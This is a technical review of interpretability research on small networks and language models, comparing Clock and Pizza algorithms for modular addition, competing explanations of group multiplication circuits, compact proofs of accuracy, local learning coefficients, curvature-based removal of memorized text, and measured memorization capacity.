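*The Clock and the Pizza* compares two transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant. Both answered every pair correctly, and both placed the numbers on almost perfect circles. An embedding with three equally strong circles has an effective rank of 6 whichever procedure uses them, so effective rank doesn't distinguish between the procedures.

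The Clock procedure multiplies sines and cosines to add two angles. The Pizza procedure averages the two positions and finds the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 5 have their midpoint on the line from 3 to 9, and so do 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. But 0 and 6 also add up to 6, and their midpoint is the centre itself, which lies on every line. The Pizza score for a candidate answer c is

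|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock score. The first factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, so a Pizza network needs several circles, each handling pairs that others handle poorly. With only its strongest circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of pairs right. With three left, it got 91.4%, while the Clock network got 100%.

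Two tests separate the procedures:

- Nudging the vector for a and nudging the vector for b should affect a Pizza score in the same way, because only their average matters. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.
- The score of the correct answer should depend on the distance between a and b in a Pizza network. A measure of how little it depends on distance, running from 0 to 1, was 0.17 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock.

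After the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%, so a looser standard of fit would not have distinguished the two. Restricted loss could also fail to distinguish them, since both formulas contain the same wave in a + b − c.

The procedure a network used depended on its architecture. Networks with stronger attention tended to use Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to do so. Many networks used neither procedure in a recognizable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy met the paper's strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the paper does not explain these arrangements.

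It is also debatable whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* examined neurons with frequency 15 in the same Pizza network. One cycle takes 59/15 ≈ 3.9 steps, so a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and below it. Neurons in a Clock network show the same kind of pattern, and both networks find the answer by combining several groups of such neurons.

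### The dispute over group multiplication

Researchers have also disagreed about what the same kind of network computes. The networks had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and their task was to combine two permutations of five objects by applying one reordering after the other. There are 120 permutations, which make 14,400 pairs.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and looks for the permutation that matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure becomes the trigonometric rule. In their main network, two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only those patterns cut the test loss by 70%. The embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120.

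Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same architecture on the same task and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. Instead, nearly every neuron took the same value across whole blocks of permutations, called *cosets*, such as all the permutations that put a given object in a given position. In their account, neurons rule out such placements, and 25 facts about which object is in which position are enough to identify any permutation.

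Stander and colleagues argue that most of the earlier evidence also fits their account. They prove that a function constant on cosets is built from only a few of the matrix patterns, so a low-rank embedding is consistent with either explanation.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. One of the matrix patterns acts on five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each permutation of the objects permutes these points in the same way. A neuron's input weights depend on where a permutation sends one of the points, so all 24 permutations that send that point to the same place give the same value, which explains the cosets. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

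This also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another, although the two are equally simple when judged by matrix size. The first set moves five points around, while the second needs at least ten, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. The better measure of simplicity became clear only after Wu and colleagues had worked out the circuit.

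### Tests that a wrong explanation can pass

Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions as well as observations. Flipping the sign of one input's embedding reduced accuracy to zero, while flipping both left it intact. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, as their account predicted.

Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. 53 is prime, so this task has no useful cosets and the coset explanation can't be right for it. Yet every intervention changed the results in the same direction as before, so the tests had confirmed features that very different circuits share. Flipping one sign gave 0% accuracy, flipping both gave 99.7%, and taking the absolute value cut the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045.

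An intervention is most informative when competing explanations predict different results. Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

### Proofs that are shorter than the table

A stricter test is to use the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the correct answers. This treats the network as a lookup table and requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to use structure in the network that lets one calculation cover many inputs.

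Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The networks give more attention weight to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so when the input is 63, 62, 62 and 62, the 63 gets about 53% of the attention.

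The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Each gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. The table shows four of these strategies, with results averaged over all the networks. "Unexplained dimensions" counts the independent quantities that a proof has to treat as unknown.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
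|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check each path through the network separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the structure within the paths | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention matrix to low rank | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The 2³⁰ figure for enumeration is exactly the size of a table with 64 scores for each input. The second proof takes about four million times less computation, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, it only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. The third proof takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker.

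The guarantees weaken because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. On the input 63, 62, 62, 62, the typical sizes of the weights put the correct answer ahead by only about 1.5. The last number also affects the scores through a direct path that skips attention, and the entries in that path are about 2.5. These entries rarely cause mistakes in practice, but a proof that treats them as unknown can't rule out a mistake on this input. Such errors have no visible structure and add up from one part of the network to the next, and Gross and colleagues identify them as the main obstacle to short proofs.

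Compact proofs are related to description length, since both are shorter when one structure covers many cases. Compressing the weights shows only that they contain some regularity, while a compact proof shows that a stated regularity is enough to guarantee correct answers. If a network has stored unrelated answers, there is no such regularity, so a proof has to check the entries one by one.

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare explanations of 100 networks trained on permutations. The proof based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. For about half the networks, the proof based on Wu and colleagues' account also guaranteed close to 0%, and many of these networks turned out to have circuits that didn't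 fit the account. A poor guarantee can reveal such a gap, but it doesn't refute an explanation by itself, because the proof's writer may have made needlessly cautious assumptions.

In some of these networks, a quantity that should have been the same for all neurons in a circuit varied. Those networks also tended to have a higher weight norm and loss. A researcher could have used the norm to identify them as unusual, but only the circuit analysis showed what was different.

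### What a number supports on its own

The strongest argument for a scalar measure, such as norm or rank, is that anyone can compute it for an image classifier or a language model without a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Stander and colleagues note that they had every possible input and a well-developed mathematical theory, and still found the circuits surprising. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

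Researchers can still use a scalar to choose which checkpoints and matrices to examine. For each of the four main measures, the table gives one intervention that would strengthen it on modular addition.

| Measure | What a fall supports by itself | Added intervention | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | The weights have become smaller overall | Compute excluded loss at the same checkpoint | How far the training answers depend on the rule |
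| Effective rank | The matrix concentrates its strength in fewer directions | Delete the main directions, then restore them and delete the rest | Whether the answers depend on the main directions |
| Description length | A shorter file preserves the training loss within the tolerance | Replace neurons with the formula from the proposed algorithm | Whether the formula accounts for what those neurons contribute |
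| Local learning coefficient | Nearby weight changes raise the loss less, if the sampler is reliable | Compute restricted and excluded loss for the weights the sampler visits | Whether the nearby low-loss weights also use the rule |

Only the test for effective rank works without a proposed algorithm, and it doesn't reveal what the directions compute.

The deletions used to compute restricted loss could also test whether the rule survived in Prakash and Martin's addition network, which lost accuracy long after it had grokked. If keeping only the network's three frequencies restored its accuracy, the rule would still be intact. Otherwise, the rule itself would have deteriorated.

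## Language models that mix stored facts and general rules

A language model has to store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because it can't work this out from other facts, but it can compute the sum of two numbers. A complexity measure for the whole model combines the complexity of everything the model stores and every rule it uses, so the total can rise even as the model replaces a lookup table with a rule on one task.

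Suppose a model holds 1,000,000 bits of facts and the full 87,000-bit table for addition modulo 113. Later it holds 1,500,000 bits of facts and a 1,000-bit rule for addition. Its description length has grown by 38%, although the part for addition has shrunk by 99%.

New skills also add to a network's total complexity. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reach a goal in a small grid, where the goal was often in the top-left corner. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region, and finally learned to go straight to the goal. With each change, its reward improved sharply and its estimated LLC rose. This is a clear case of a better solution having a higher LLC, though Elliott and colleagues tested it only in the grid.

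### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the LLC of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters as it learned to predict text. They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, then looked for changes in the network during each stage.

| Training steps | LLC | What the network learned |
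|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | rose | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | rose | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | fell | Attention to the previous token, in two first-layer heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | rose | Induction heads |

An *induction head* looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came next. This is a general rule because it works for any repeated sequence, including one that never appeared in training. The LLC was rising while the induction head formed, probably because the network was adding the rule to its stored sequences rather than replacing them. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the earlier fall may involve interactions between heads, but they have no explanation for it. They found no significant changes after step 17,000.

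They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on in-context linear regression, with a new task for every sequence. By step 40,000 it had learned to infer tasks from examples. From then until step 320,000, the network became simpler, as shown by a marked fall in the LLC, but also less general, as its predictions got worse for inputs of unusual size. Many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero over the same period, which may explain part of the fall in the LLC.

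Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to establish a causal link between the LLC and these changes, despite the word "Drives" in the title. Unlike with restricted loss, researchers can use the LLC to tell when to look for a new circuit without knowing what the circuit computes.

### The LLC of a single attention head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the LLC of individual attention heads in the same kind of two-layer language model. For each head, they let the sampler change only that head's weights. They could also restrict the data, for example by computing the loss only on code.

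In the second layer, the heads with low LLC estimates tended to follow simple algorithms, such as induction or matching brackets. The heads with high estimates had memorized many *multigrams*, common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens between them. Among these heads, the estimate rose with the number of memorized multigrams. Wang and colleagues also grouped the heads automatically by the shape of their LLC curves over training, and the groups matched the types they had identified from the heads' behaviour.

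Within one network, rule-like heads scored lower than table-like ones, as originally hypothesized. But a low estimate is ambiguous because weights that have no effect don't raise the LLC. An idle head could score as low as an induction head, and only a test such as removing the head would distinguish them.

Two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on ordinary text, but one had a much higher estimate on code alone. Removing that head most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which are common in code.

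Wang and colleagues also estimated the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. From about the third stage of training, these estimates fell relative to those on ordinary text. They interpret this as the heads losing information about simple multigrams while beginning to perform other computations, including predicting longer patterns that need both layers. The LLC of a whole head would not have shown this change.

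They trust the order of their estimates but not the absolute values, and they needed the full curves over training to group the heads with confidence. All these results come from a two-layer model with no feed-forward parts.

### Removing the weights that few examples use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, whose training data are public. They split its weight matrices into components and removed the ones that, when changed, barely affect the loss on average.

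For each matrix, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations entering the matrix and the loss gradients at its output. Pairing each main direction of the activations with each main direction of the gradients gives a set of simple components that add up to the original matrix. The approximate curvature of a component is the product of the strengths of its two directions. They kept the components with the largest products until these reached 60% of the total. For example, if the gradient directions have strengths 3 and 1, and the activation directions 4 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The total is 20, so the first component is enough.

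Memorized text can be found among the flat components, even though earlier research found sharp curvature around memorized examples, because curvature is averaged over all the examples. Suppose each of 1,000 memorized examples depends on its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that example and zero for the others. Each of these directions then has an average curvature of only 0.1. A direction that every example depends on, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average of 1 and ranks well above them.

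The result is also compatible with the high LLC of memorizing heads, because the exact LLC does not depend on how steeply a direction curves. The 1,000 private directions would together add 500 to it, while the shared direction would add only ½.

### What the model lost

Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of feed-forward layers 23, 24 and 25. They gave the model 64 tokens of a memorized training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on famous quotations they had not used to choose the edit. BalancedSubnet, an existing method, uses known memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

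| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Remove low-curvature components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Remove small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing small singular values worked almost as well as using curvature, so this result is weak evidence that curvature itself matters. The difference was larger in the 1-billion-parameter version, which still recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular-value edit.

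A separate experiment gives better evidence about lookup tables because it used an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. Before the curvature edit, the network reproduced 81.6% of these false labels; afterward, it reproduced 3.5%. Its accuracy on the same pictures rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on unseen pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network must have contained a fairly good general rule that the stored labels were overriding.

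The edited language model kept most of its other abilities, but not equally:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Common facts survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on relations such as a country's largest city hardly changed, while accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell 78% relative to its original level. This fits the averaging argument, since directions shared by many texts have higher average curvature.

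### Why arithmetic suffered

Arithmetic was among the most damaged abilities. If low curvature identified lookup tables, arithmetic should have survived wherever the model had learned a rule. In one word problem, the edited model correctly reproduced the original reasoning up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, then gave 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of hard mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science questions in the same benchmark stayed at about 26%.

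Merullo and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that the model memorized many arithmetic problems or that it calculates with precise directions it rarely uses for other text. They cite evidence for both kinds of mechanism. One group of researchers found language models doing arithmetic with a collection of narrow heuristics, and another found them adding with trigonometry. The edit can't distinguish these possibilities, because a trigonometric circuit and a lookup table would both have low average curvature on general text if the model used them only for arithmetic.

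Low curvature therefore shows that a component is narrowly used, but not that it stores answers. Researchers would have to examine the circuit that the edit damaged to find out whether it stores answers to addition problems.

Curvature is also a limited measure of memorization in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that curvature on training pictures diverges from curvature on unseen ones as a model starts to memorize. But the curvature for a single picture didn't reflect how many copies of it the training set contained.

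### Counting memorized bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure memorization by code length. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. The memorized information in a passage is the number of bits needed to encode it with the reference model, minus the number needed with whichever of the two models encodes it in fewer bits.

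If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits. If both need 150, it has memorized nothing, even if it can recite the passage. The result depends on the choice of reference, because a model that had learned a useful rule missing from the reference would appear to have memorized the passages where the rule helps.

Random strings avoid this problem because they contain no rule. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits and each string takes 704. They trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings until the total number of memorized bits stopped growing. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9%.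 At about 3.6 bits per parameter, a million-parameter model can store roughly 5,100 of these strings.

On real text, test loss began to improve only when the training set held more information than the model could store. Morris and colleagues say "grokking" begins at this point, but they compared models trained on different amounts of data rather than tracking a delayed change in a single run.

One possible explanation is that a model with no spare capacity has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns. This can't be the only way models learn general rules, since the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied learned one despite having spare capacity.

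The experiments also show why a model reciting a training passage is weak evidence that it memorized the passage. After Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from a large training set, models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen. These successful completions came from predicting the text well.

The capacity figure varies between set-ups. Song and Ye found 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 2 to 4 bits per parameter to estimate the size of closed language models from the facts they know. At that capacity, a model that knows 100 billion bits of facts would need at least 25 to 50 billion parameters.

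*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much information is stored in adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. The adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored about 2 bits per adapter parameter and may be able to store more. In some other runs, the measured storage was zero even though training had clearly changed the model. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, for example, the code length of unseen random strings fell from 1,068 to about 840 bits, but the measure counts only strings encoded in fewer than 704 bits.

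### Grokking during pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. An input's *pathway* is the list of experts that handle it at each layer.

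Li and colleagues measured two properties of these pathways on training examples whose loss was already low and stable. *Pathway distance* is the number of changes needed to turn one input's list of experts into another's. *Pathway consistency* is how similar the routing stays from one layer to the next. Distance was low at first, when nearly all inputs took the same path, then rose as the model memorized, and later fell. Consistency kept improving after the loss had levelled off.

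They compared these measures with test accuracy at up to ten checkpoints, after lightly training each checkpoint to follow instructions. The table shows the correlations.

| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
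| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

Pathways tracked accuracy much better than loss did, but this doesn't show that they can predict it, because Li and colleagues needed test results to choose where to start. They used only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its steady rise. They also didn't include the number of training steps as a simple control, though it might track accuracy just as closely over that period.

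The evidence for grokking in OLMoE is also less direct than in modular addition. OLMoE sees most of its training text about once, so a low loss on a passage may come from general knowledge of the language rather than memorization. The analysis focused on test questions that the model eventually answered correctly and grouped them by when it did so. Grouping them this way makes a late rise in each group's accuracy likely, whatever its cause.

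### Tests on models with billions of parameters

Sampling becomes a problem when the LLC is applied to larger models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that at standard settings the sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions. A pull toward the trained weights that is strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determines the result. Urdshals and colleagues tested quantization on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues mention that the LLC has been used on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, but nobody knows the true LLC of such models.

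Ji and colleagues therefore calculated curvature directly and compared it with a circuit they had identified by intervention. The circuit helps Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, close nested brackets. They measured all 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers at 154 checkpoints. The curvature of a part's weights tended to rise as removing that part had a larger effect on the predictions, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of the constrained directions in each part was more specific, but it didn't track the growth of circuit parts that had already formed.

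Pythia-1B had only partly learned the task. It chose the right closing bracket as its next token 59.5% of the time, and when it erred, it often opened another bracket instead. The comparison tests whether curvature tracks a component's importance, and it has no memorizing control. The evidence that a lower LLC separates rule-like heads from memorizing ones still comes from the 3-million-parameter model, and the evidence that LLC falls during grokking comes from networks trained on arithmetic.

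Weight norm and effective rank are of little help with larger models either, because both change during ordinary training. Merrill and colleagues saw the norm grow, and Yunis and colleagues saw the rank fall.
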